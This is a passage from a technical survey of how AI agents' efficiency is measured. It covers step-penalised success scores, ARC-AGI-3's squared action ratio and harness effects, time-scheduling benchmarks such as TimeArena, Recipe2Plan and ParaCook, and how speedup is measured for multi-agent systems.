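|---|---|---|---|---|
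| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 40.3% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4 with a text list of the screen | 15 | 11.7% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with screenshot and text list | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% | 5.8% |

The agent with the highest success rate also has the highest efficiency scores, and Abhyankar and colleagues note that the agents' ranking stays largely the same. But there are large exceptions. GPT-4o with a screenshot and a text list solved less than a third as many tasks as Agent S2 with Claude 3.7, yet got a higher efficiency score. It kept 78% of its success rate after both deductions. Unless it often took fewer steps than the human sequence, its failed attempts must have averaged no more than about 3 of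 the 15 allowed steps. Its good score therefore seems to be due in large part to giving up early.

The paper's headline range of 2.7 to 4.3 times the necessary steps comes from one agent's success rate divided by its two scores. For Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, 41.4/15.6 ≈ 2.7 and 41.4/9.6 ≈ 4.3. With $\bar e$ for the average ratio of human to agent steps over the successful runs, and $m$ for the penalty multiplier, the division gives

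$$\frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{WES}} = \frac{1}{\bar e \, m}$$

The quotient measures extra steps only if $m = 1$, which would require every failed run to end immediately. If this agent's failures averaged 25 of the 50 allowed steps, $m$ would be 0.5 and the successful runs would have taken only about 1.3 times the human steps. In the worked example, the same division gives 0.40/0.18 ≈ 2.2 for agent B, which overstates its inefficiency because B took exactly twice the human steps on each success.

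Even without the penalty, $1/\bar e$ differs from the ordinary average of how many times the human step count the agent used. If an agent succeeds on two tasks with 1 and 4 times the human steps, the average ratio of human steps to agent steps is 0.625, which gives $1/\bar e = 1.6$, while the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5. The scores show that the agents were inefficient overall, but calculating the number of extra steps on successful tasks requires the step counts.

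### Why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

SPL also inspired the scoring of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. In each game, the player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, which the player must complete in order.

An action is an input to the game, so reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains this with the foundation's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Learning a game can take data, time, computing or risk, and the foundation chose the number of actions to stand for all of them. An agent that works out the rules quickly needs fewer actions than one that tries moves blindly. Counting actions also puts people and machines on the same scale.

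The score ignores thinking time, so it doesn't measure completion time. This suits these games because nothing moves between turns. An agent that thinks for an hour before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately. People who finished a game took a median of about 8 minutes. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness that lets a model look back at earlier screens, reports that the official set-up allows an agent's run to last up to 12 hours.

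### The squared ratio, the cap and the level weights

The current scoring rules date from 14 April 2026, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records. The score for a completed level is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a_\ell$ is the agent's number of actions and $h_\ell$ is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores 0. This is the form that Han and colleagues give for the official scorer. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32 and contradicts the maximum of 115% stated in the same paper.

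The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public. For each level, it ranks the people who finished from fewest actions to most and takes the upper median, which is third place if four or five finished. In one public game, only two of twelve players finished the last level, so the one who used more actions sets the baseline for that level.

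Later levels count for more, because the first is a tutorial that even random moves sometimes complete. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completed the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell}\right)$$

The first term is the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses. The total score is the average over all games.

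Squaring makes the penalty for inefficiency much steeper than in SPL. An agent that takes twice the human number of actions keeps a quarter of the credit for the level, and one that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of a game with twice the human actions, and another matches the human on three levels and then gets stuck. The first scores 25% and the second 40%. With the plain ratio they would score 50% and 40%, so squaring reverses the order. *ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring on the grounds that half credit is too much for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. That is a judgement about learning ability, and a user who only wants the game finished would prefer the first agent.

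The cap prevents a lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. If a person needs 20 actions and an agent finishes in 2, the uncapped squared ratio would be 100. With the cap, the score stops rising once the agent uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing these rules. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, so a strict baseline measured luck. Under the cap, a player who clearly beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

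Official runs also have a deadline counted in actions. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. Completing the level at that point would earn only 4%, so *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. But that leaves out the later levels, which a stopped agent can't reach. An agent might need many actions to discover the rules on level 2 and then play levels 3 to 5 efficiently.

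Han and colleagues found some evidence of such a loss. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the 25 public games, giving it images of the screen instead of text, and many runs hit the limits before the game was finished. When they raised the limits to 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, the score rose from 47.3 to 51.7. Because they raised both limits at once, the separate effect of the action limit is unknown.

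### Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The foundation's official scores come from 55 semi-private games. It doesn't publish these games, but it tests models on them through the model providers' services. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

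The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for all providers and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The foundation now reports both results, using the Standard harness to compare models from different companies and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its own provider's features.

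Mixing scores from the two setups produces false comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to this error. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had itself published the comparison.

A similar problem may affect The Decoder's earlier comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the 38.3% in July, from runs with retained reasoning and condensed history. A threefold rise fits Sol's official score on the public games (13.3%) much better than its 7.8%. The 38.3% is therefore probably a score on the public games, where Opus 5 scored 40.7% in the official harness.

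With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after agents could finish the games. It now says that frontier models generally play within the human range once they understand a game.

Scores this close to the maximum no longer separate good agents from better ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored a perfect 100 in Han and colleagues' harness with 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. Han and colleagues also report total actions, because runs with different numbers of actions can get the same score. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in a standard coding harness and 99.2% in one where the model writes and tests a program of the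 game's rules. Results on public games are weaker evidence than the official scores, because developers can tune a harness to those games and, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, newer models may have seen them in training.

### Reporting speed and success separately

A tester can report success and speed as two separate numbers to avoid deciding how much one is worth relative to the other. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Readers can ignore agents that aren't on the frontier and choose among those that are according to their own needs.

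ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* takes this approach with money in place of time. It plots each model's score against its cost and joins the points for different levels of reasoning effort. These are the figures for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
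| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In the Standard harness, maximum effort has both the highest score and the lowest cost, so there is no trade-off. With the adapter, only maximum and high effort are on the frontier. High effort scores 1.3 points higher but costs $1,485 more, and readers can decide whether the gain is worth the money. All the Standard results are worse than both of these adapter results.

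ARC Prize doesn't publish a completion time for each setting, but it reports that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort. The score doesn't include completion time.

On the phone-app benchmark from the previous section, the ranking of two models depends on how heavily the score weights time. GLM-5.2 completed slightly more tasks than Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (58% against 56%) but took almost five times as long. Both are on the frontier. Success rate alone would put GLM slightly ahead. Multiplying success by a plain time ratio would put Qwen ahead by a factor of almost five, and squaring the ratio would raise that to more than twenty. A user who needs the app by tonight could reasonably choose GLM, while one waiting at the screen could choose Qwen.

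A frontier doesn't identify a single best agent, so it is awkward for a leaderboard or for training, where a developer needs one number to improve. It can also include a useless agent that stops immediately and solves nothing, because no other agent is faster. A tester can exclude such an agent by requiring a minimum success rate and comparing completion times only among the agents that reach it.

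## Can agents schedule several jobs so that all are done as early as possible?

The scores in the previous section measure each task separately. But users often give an agent several jobs at once, and parts of those jobs may run without its attention. For example, a coding agent can start a long set of tests and update the documentation while they run. To find out whether agents use this waiting time, researchers give them several jobs in a simulated environment and ask them to finish everything as quickly as possible. Most of these tests involve cooking, because recipes include both hands-on steps and steps that run unattended.

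### A kettle and a chopping board

Suppose an agent has to make tea and chop vegetables. The kettle takes 5 minutes to boil, pouring takes 2 minutes and chopping takes 4. Once the agent has switched the kettle on, it can do something else while the water boils. Pouring and chopping each occupy the agent, so it can't do both at once.

The makespan is the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. If the agent does the jobs one after another, the makespan is 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 minutes. If it chops while the water heats, it finishes chopping at minute 4, waits a minute, and pours from minute 5 to minute 7, so the makespan is 7 minutes.

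No plan can be shorter than that, because pouring has to follow boiling. The longest chain of actions that must follow one another is the critical path, which here takes 5 + 2 = 7 minutes. The actions that occupy the agent set a second limit, since it can only do one of them at a time. They add up to 6 minutes here. In general, for a single agent,

$$\text{makespan} \ \ge\ \max(\text{critical path},\ \text{total time of the actions that occupy the agent})$$

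Now suppose that chopping takes 6 minutes without interruption and that the agent must pour as soon as the water boils. A greedy agent starts the kettle first and never stands idle. It chops until minute 6 and pours until minute 8, but the water boiled at minute 5, so the plan breaks the rule. Starting the kettle a minute later doesn't help, because the agent would have to interrupt its chopping to do so. The shortest valid plan takes 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 minutes, whether the agent chops first or waits idle for the water to boil, pours, and then chops.

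The formula still gives a lower limit of 8 minutes, so the pouring rule adds 5 minutes. If the agent could pause its chopping, it could chop for 5 minutes, pour for 2 and chop for the last minute, finishing in 8 minutes without breaking the rule. To schedule well, an agent therefore has to identify which actions run unattended, which it can interrupt, and when it should stay idle.

### Do agents use the time when nothing needs them?

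*TIMEARENA* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is a text simulation of 30 jobs in cooking, housework and laboratory work. Only some actions occupy the agent. Actions also occupy objects, so the agent can't cook soup in a pot while water is boiling in it.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to make tea and do the laundry. The actions add up to 47 minutes (printed as 46). The washing machine runs for 20 minutes and hanging up the clothes takes 5. The agent can make the tea while the machine runs, so both jobs can be done in 25 minutes, the length of the critical path.

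The agent writes one action at a time, and the simulation reports either that the action has started or why it is impossible. The agent learns an action's exact duration only when the action starts. A run ends when the agent completes all the jobs, uses up 40 simulated minutes per job, or writes five wrong actions in a row.

Zhang and colleagues report the share of the work completed, the share completed per minute, the success rate, and the average completion time of successful runs. Because this average leaves out failures, the comparison is clearest on a set of jobs that a model never failed. GPT-4, the strongest of the seven models they tested, completed all ten pairs of household jobs. It took 34.5 simulated minutes on average, 46% longer than the 23.6 minutes of a reference schedule. The reference follows a greedy rule, which can miss the shortest schedule, so the gap to the best possible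 time may be larger.

Much of the lost time was unnecessary waiting. More than half of the models' valid actions were "wait", and in most of those cases the agent could have done something useful instead. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before each action helped a little. On single household jobs, which it always completed with or without this prompt, its average completion time fell from 17.2 minutes to 15.5. The reference time was 12.8 minutes.

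In another experiment, the researchers allowed only one pot, one fryer and one oven. GPT-4's average time for pairs of cooking jobs barely changed (52.6 minutes before, 51.6 after), and they conclude that it rarely tried to cook two things at once. This is weaker evidence because its success rate fell from 70% to 50%, so the averages cover only seven successful runs before the change and five after.

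The other six models completed only one set of three jobs between them. Several alternated between waiting and repeating a wrong action until the time ran out. Waiting counted as a valid action, so the limit of five wrong actions in a row didn't stop them.

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same skill with slow software tools instead of kettles. The agent receives two or three separate jobs, such as comparing two files and renaming one, or finding a social media post and commenting on it. It makes one tool call per turn and can work on another job while it waits for the result. The benchmark contains 712 sets of jobs, and the agent scores on a set only if it gets every job right.

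GPT-4.1 had the highest score of the 19 models, at 38.1%, and GPT-5 scored 31.3%. GPT-4.1 got 67% of the individual jobs right, so part of the difficulty is getting two or three right in the same run. Delays also lowered scores for two models that Shi and colleagues tested both ways. Averaged over all the sets, Qwen2.5-72B scored about 40% with immediate results and 31% with delays, and Llama-3.3-70B scored about 13% and 5%. Weaker models often made the next call in a job before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes made up the missing value.

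Longer delays lowered most scores further. With a delay of two turns, GPT-4.1's score fell from 38.1% to 26.4%, but Qwen-Max's rose from 25.6% to 30.8%.

To measure how well agents use idle time, the researchers record the same-task streak, the longest run of consecutive turns an agent spends on one job. A short streak means the agent switches often. GPT-4.1 had a fairly short streak, but so did some small models that failed most of the sets. DeepSeek-V3.1 did comparatively well with a longer streak. An agent can also score worse on this measure because it stays on its last job after finishing all the others.

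The average number of turns covers only successful runs, which again makes weak models look better than they are. Qwen3-8B needed about as many turns as GPT-4.1 for two jobs but solved less than half as many of these pairs.

### When the agent has to hold back

TimeArena doesn't limit how long an agent may wait between one action and the next, as a rule that it must pour as soon as the water boils would. *Haste Makes Waste* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such limits in Recipe2Plan, a test where an agent cooks two recipes at once. The test has 65 pairs made from 29 recipes. An average recipe has 13 actions, three or four of which run unattended, and about three limits on waiting.

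The recipes list how long each action takes, which actions the agent can pause, and the time limits. The agent has to work out which actions run unattended, which depend on others, and when both recipes need the same appliance. If it tries something impossible, it gets an error message and can usually correct itself, but breaking a time limit ends the run immediately.

Wu and colleagues ran every pair with and without the time limits. The models date from 2024:

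| Planner | Success without time limits | Success with time limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Simple search program | 100% | 100% |

The search program considers long unattended actions first and backtracks at dead ends. Its perfect score shows that every pair has a valid plan, but the comparison favours the program. It works from a correct list of all the constraints, while the models have to infer some of them from the text. The researchers also used the program's own plans to select the pairs, so a pair it couldn't solve was unlikely to enter the test.

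The recipe pairs were chosen to have plenty of unattended time but also time limits that reduced how much of it the program could use. A greedy plan would probably break one of these limits. GPT-4o's 21.5% therefore applies to deliberately difficult pairs, and the figure might be higher for random ones.

In one failure, GPT-4o was planning how to make vada, a fried lentil snack. It heated the oil first because this step runs unattended. The recipe requires frying to start within five minutes of the oil being hot, but the agent still had to blend, slice, mix and shape the ingredients. The search program did most of this preparation before heating the oil.

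Missing information explains only a small part of the failures. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct list of unattended actions, dependencies and appliance conflicts, its success rate rose from 21.5% to 27.7%.

They then told GPT-4o, with the same list, to put validity before speed and cook the recipes one by one. Its success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.2%, and the share of actions it completed from 61% to 86%. Trying to save time had evidently caused many of the failures. But this trial changed both the priority and the method, so it doesn't show how much the new priority alone would have helped.

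GPT-4o still failed on half the pairs, even though it no longer had to overlap two recipes. Following a recipe in order can also break a time limit. One recipe for baked potatoes lists melting the butter, then cutting the potato for ten minutes, then pouring the butter over it. The cook must pour the butter within two minutes of melting it, and so has to melt it later than listed.

### How can relative efficiency exceed 100% when most runs fail?

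GPT-4o's relative efficiency with time limits was 109.5%, although nearly four out of five runs failed. The 109.5% figure comes from comparing unfinished runs with the early part of the search program's plans.

Wu and colleagues first calculate how much of the unattended time the agent used for other work:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{total duration of the completed actions} - \text{time elapsed}}{\text{total duration of the completed unattended actions}}$$

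In the first kettle example, the 7-minute plan saves 4 of the 11 minutes and includes 5 unattended minutes, so its efficiency is 4/5, or 80%. In the second example, the greedy plan saves 5 of 13 minutes and scores 100% even though it breaks the rule, while the valid 13-minute plan scores 0%.

Relative efficiency divides the agent's efficiency by that of the search program. If the agent's run ends after five actions, the comparison uses only the first five actions of the program's plan. Suppose the agent has used 9 of 10 unattended minutes by then, and the program has used 8 of 10 because it delays an action that would otherwise finish too early. The agent's relative efficiency is 112.5%, even though its run failed because it acted too soon. The program can also miss the fastest plan, so even a successful run could exceed 100%.

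The paper's combined score avoids most of this problem by counting failed runs as zero. GPT-4o scores 20.5% with time limits. Dividing this by its success rate of 21.5% gives an average relative efficiency of about 95% for the successful runs. If the 109.5% is an average over all runs, the failed runs averaged about 113%, so they looked more efficient on average than the successful ones.

### Is planning ahead the main weakness?

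Wu and colleagues blame the failures on global planning, the ability to choose an action with the rest of the schedule in mind. To test this, they gave GPT-4o a list of the actions it could validly start at each step, in addition to the correct constraints. It then made far fewer invalid moves, but its success rate barely improved.

This shows that knowing which actions are possible now isn't enough. Heating the oil is a valid first action in the vada recipe, and the problem appears only later. But an agent can also fail because it miscalculates the time or forgets a limit stated in the recipe, and the test doesn't separate these errors from a lack of foresight.

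Letting models revise a complete plan didn't help much. The researchers took 20 cases that GPT-4o had failed and gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, detailed criticism of the plan over ten rounds. Each model fixed only three. When asked to speed up 18 plans that already worked, GPT-4o kept 10 valid and o1-mini kept 8, and the plans that stayed valid became slightly less efficient on average.

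*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models and reports different results. It uses a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, where one language model plans for up to three cooks, who walk across a grid to fetch ingredients, chop, cook and serve. Walking takes one time unit per square, chopping takes 4 units, cooking in a pot takes 16 and cooking in a pan takes 24. The model is given all these times. In the basic set-up, it writes the complete list of actions for every cook before the simulation starts.

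The benchmark has 360 test cases with one to four dishes each. GPT-5 completed 65.0% of them with the basic prompt, compared with 47.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.2% for Qwen3-Max-Preview. GPT-5 completed 72.9% when the prompt asked it to write out its reasoning step by step.

The main speed score divides the completion time of each successful run by a very loose upper limit, which assumes that the cooks do everything one after another and cross the whole kitchen for each step. GPT-5's 27.3% is therefore a percentage of that limit and doesn't measure how close its plans come to the best possible time. As in TimeArena, each model's average covers only the cases it solved.

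People also played a small subset of the cases and completed all of them. At medium difficulty, GPT-5 also completed every case but took 16% longer on average (85.2 time units, compared with 73.7 for people). At the hardest level, it completed only half of the cases.

In successful runs on hard cases, GPT-5 took 14.6 units longer than people, and walking accounted for 13.7 of those units. It spent slightly less time waiting than people did. This suggests that overlapping the work wasn't its main problem, though poor scheduling may have caused some of the extra walking, for instance if the model assigned a job to the wrong cook.

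*ParaCook* also includes abstract versions of the problem, without a kitchen. The model receives a list of subtasks with their durations and dependencies, and assigns the subtasks to a given number of agents. A solver calculates the optimal schedule for comparison. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 produced a valid schedule every time. Their makespans were 1–7% longer than the optimum according to the paper's text, and 2–9% longer according to its results table.

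Claude Opus 4.1 could therefore schedule well on paper, yet it failed most of the kitchen cases. Typical errors were sending a cook to a square occupied by a workstation, using a workstation from too far away, and picking something up with full hands. Claude completed 55% of all easy cases when it reasoned step by step without feedback, and 96% of easy cases in a subset of the benchmark when it planned in batches and saw the result of each batch.

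These results are compatible with Recipe2Plan's diagnosis of poor global planning. ParaCook sets minimum but no maximum waiting times between actions, so the cooks can leave finished rice in the pot without spoiling it. A greedy schedule is much safer under these rules. GPT-5's near-optimal abstract schedules show that it can arrange work around known durations and dependencies, but not that it would have delayed heating the oil.

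### What a simulated clock leaves out

None of these tests counts the time the agent spends thinking. TimeArena and Recipe2Plan advance the clock only for actions and waiting. ParaCook's clock starts after the model has written its plan, so even an hour of planning adds nothing to the measured time. AsyncTool counts every turn the same, whether the model takes a second or five minutes to write it.

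The effect depends on how long the agent thinks. If the agent in the first kettle example needs half a minute to decide on each action, it switches on the kettle at 0:30, chops from 1:00 to 5:00, decides to pour while the water is still heating, and finishes at 7:30. Only the first decision adds to the makespan, because the agent makes the other two while the kettle is on.

If each decision takes 2 minutes, the agent switches on the kettle at minute 2, chops from minute 4 to 8, and pours from minute 10 to 12. A simple script that does the steps one after another without thinking would finish sooner, in 11 minutes, but the simulated clock would still show only 7 minutes for the agent. As in the double-spacing example, the ranking depends on whether the clock includes thinking time.

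Actions in the simulations are also more predictable than real ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that every action in Recipe2Plan runs without delay or failure. In TimeArena, cooking beef doesn't occupy the agent, although a real cook would have to turn it. In ParaCook, cooks can walk through each other. A plan with no slack can score perfectly under these conditions but fail when a tool takes a minute longer than expected.

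Thinking time matters most when one action must immediately follow another. The valid 13-minute plan for the kettle requires the agent to pour at minute 5. An agent that waits until the water boils to decide what to do will break the rule, unless it can decide instantly.

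## Does dividing the work among several agents finish it sooner?

An agent working alone can do other work while it waits, but it has to take every action itself, one after another. Several agents can act at the same time. Whether they finish sooner depends on how evenly they divide the work and how much extra work dividing it creates.

### How a main agent delegates

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, test language models as the main agent of such a group. One of their eight kinds of task is to download about eleven files from a simulated website that also offers drafts, previews and outdated copies with similar names. The main agent can't download anything itself, so it divides the files among sub-agents that it creates, choosing each one's role, model and tools and writing each a brief. The sub-agents work at the same time, each with its own history, and send back their results.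 The main agent then combines them, or delegates again if something is missing.

The main agent needs every sub-agent's report before it can finish combining them, so the slowest sub-agent sets the completion time. Adding sub-agents also makes it more likely that at least one will be slow. Suppose a sub-agent usually takes 10 minutes, but one time in five it gets stuck and takes 30. One sub-agent then takes 14 minutes on average. If eight run in parallel and get stuck independently, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 83%, and the average wait is almost 27 minutes.

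In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) used up to eight copies of an agent on search and research tasks. Each copy attempted the whole task rather than a part of it, and another agent then searched through their histories and wrote a single answer. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 30.0 for one attempt to 47.9 for eight. The eight attempts and the merging cost about eight and a half times as much as one attempt, and running more attempts made the process slower. This kind of parallel work improves accuracy but can't save time, because every copy does the full task and the merging has to wait for the last one.

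### Critical steps

Researchers can also measure a group's speed in steps instead of seconds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, count critical steps, a measure they trace to the Kimi Team's report on Kimi K2.5, a model trained to direct sub-agents. It applies the idea of the critical path to a group of agents:

$$C_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{main}} + \sum_{g} \max_{i} N_{g,i}$$

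$N_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the main agent takes, including one for each call that starts a set of sub-agents. $N_{g,i}$ is the number of steps that sub-agent $i$ takes in the $g$-th set. Only the largest $N_{g,i}$ in each set counts.

Suppose the main agent takes 6 steps, one of which starts three sub-agents that take 4, 5 and 20 steps. The run has 26 critical steps and 35 steps in total. Wu and colleagues also divide the total by the critical steps to get a speedup ratio, which is 1.35 here. Splitting the sub-agents' work more evenly, into 9, 10 and 10 steps, would have reduced the critical steps to 16 and raised the ratio to 2.2.

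The ratio can also rise without any benefit. If the main agent in the uneven case started five more sub-agents that each repeated the 20-step search, the total would grow to 135 steps and the ratio to 5.2. The run would still have 26 critical steps, so the answer would arrive no sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore advise reading the ratio together with accuracy, critical steps and total tokens.

### A gain of 3.0 that saves ten minutes

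Gao and colleagues use a similar ratio based on seconds:

$$\text{Parallelism Gain} = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

The gain is the total duration of all model and tool calls by all the agents, divided by the wall-clock time of the whole run. A gain near 1 means that almost none of the calls overlapped.

This measure divides the group's total working time by its completion time, so it doesn't show how much sooner the group finishes than a single agent would. Suppose a single agent would need 60 minutes for a task. In a group, a main agent plans for 10 minutes, waits while five sub-agents work in parallel for 20, 25, 25, 30 and 30 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes merging their results. The group uses 150 agent-minutes and finishes in 50 minutes, so its gain is 150/50 = 3.0. But the user gets the result only 60/50 = 1.2 times as fast as from the single agent.

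The other 90 agent-minutes are extra work. Planning and merging took 20, and the sub-agents spent 70 finding out things that a single agent would have had to find out only once. The real speedup is the gain multiplied by the ratio of the single agent's time to the group's total working time:

$$\frac{T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{wall}}} = \text{gain} \times \frac{T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}}} = 3.0 \times \frac{60}{150} = 1.2$$

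Congestion can inflate the gain too. If five model calls take 10 seconds each when run alone but 20 seconds each when run together, the gain is 100/20 = 5. Running them one after another would have taken 50 seconds, so the real speedup is only 2.5.

Gao and colleagues found that running more sub-agents at once didn't guarantee a higher gain. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and had the highest gain, but its average score over the eight kinds of task was 38.6, well below GPT-5.4's 50.5. Without completion times for a single agent, these gains don't show whether any of the groups saved time.

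A group can still be worth using for the quality of its results. Gao and colleagues let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until its total cost matched that of a group directed by the same model. The group did better on three of four tasks, including long survey articles, where it scored 40.5 and the single agent scored 31.3. The group could choose among six models for its sub-agents, so part of its advantage may come from the other models.

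### Why parallel work can be slower

*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent on nine tasks, including a set of browser games, an online shop and a mathematics reference book. Every system used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers measured speed as the number of words in the finished files divided by the wall-clock time, which is only a rough measure because a system that writes longer files scores higher. Another model checked the files against 21 to 37 quality criteria per task.

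| System | Words per second | Quality criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, working alone | 17.2 | 97.1% |
| Flow | 13.4 | 81.2% |
| MacNet | 15.9 | 62.1% |
| SquidAgent | 38.1 | 98.2% |

Flow runs its workers in parallel on separate copies of the project, and it was slower than the single agent on all nine tasks. MacNet, a network of agents that draft and review, was slower on six and faster on three.

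Lin and colleagues explain such slowdowns by two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids. The first is re-exploration, in which each new worker has to learn the structure of the project before doing anything useful, whereas a single agent learns it once and keeps it in its history. The second is alignment. Workers that can't see each other's files may choose different names for the same function or different symbols for the same quantity, and these conflicts then have to be fixed.

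The paper's own system, SquidAgent, starts each worker with a copy of the main agent's conversation, so the worker has the plan and earlier decisions. Before the workers start, the main agent also writes shared conventions for names, formats and connections between the parts. SquidAgent finished 2.6 times faster than Claude Code on average.

Tests on four of the tasks support this explanation. Without the copied conversation, SquidAgent's output fell from 42.9 words per second to 30.9, and without the written conventions it fell to 32.6. Copying the conversation also adds computation, because ten workers have to process the same history ten times unless the provider caches it.

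### Serial or parallel?

SquidAgent doesn't always divide the work. The main agent first sorts the subtasks into layers, so that each layer depends only on earlier ones. The subtasks within a layer could therefore run at the same time, and SquidAgent compares the cost of doing so with the cost of doing them one by one. In terms of time, parallel work pays if

$$\sum_i t_i \;>\; \max_i t_i + C_{\text{explore}} + C_{\text{align}}$$

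where $t_i$ is the time for subtask $i$ and the two $C$ terms are the costs of re-exploration and alignment.

SquidAgent uses predicted output tokens instead of time, because models predict the length of their output better than its duration. It counts no tokens for re-exploration, since the workers inherit the conversation. For alignment, it counts the tokens needed to write the conventions. It divides the serial total by the parallel total and runs the layer in parallel only if the ratio exceeds 1.9. The margin above 1 allows for errors in the predictions.

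Suppose a layer consists of four chapters of 3,000 tokens each, and the conventions take 1,000 tokens. The ratio is 12,000/4,000 = 3, so the workers write the chapters in parallel. With only two chapters, the ratio is 6,000/4,000 = 1.5, and the main agent writes both itself, even though the estimate slightly favours parallel work.

The mathematics reference book shows why this caution can help. It has six chapters and four appendices, and the appendices refer to each other and to the chapters. SquidAgent produced 34–41 words per second when Lin and colleagues lowered the margin enough for it to write the appendices in parallel, compared with 45–51 when the main agent wrote them one after another. The evidence for 1.9 as a general threshold is weaker, because they chose it using this task, which is also one of the nine in their comparison.

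Dividing every layer that could be divided cut the average speed on the four tasks from 42.9 words per second to 29.1. That is still faster than Claude Code's 22.4 on the same tasks, so shared context and conventions helped even without the rule. The rule doesn't account for slow tools, and it treats a whole layer the same way even if only some of its subtasks suit parallel work.

### Searching for a faster workflow

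Some groups of agents follow a fixed workflow in which, for example, one agent solves a problem, another checks the solution and a third writes the answer. Companies may run the same workflow thousands of times, for instance in customer support, so the savings from a faster version can outweigh the effort of finding it. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) presents LAWA, a method for finding faster versions.

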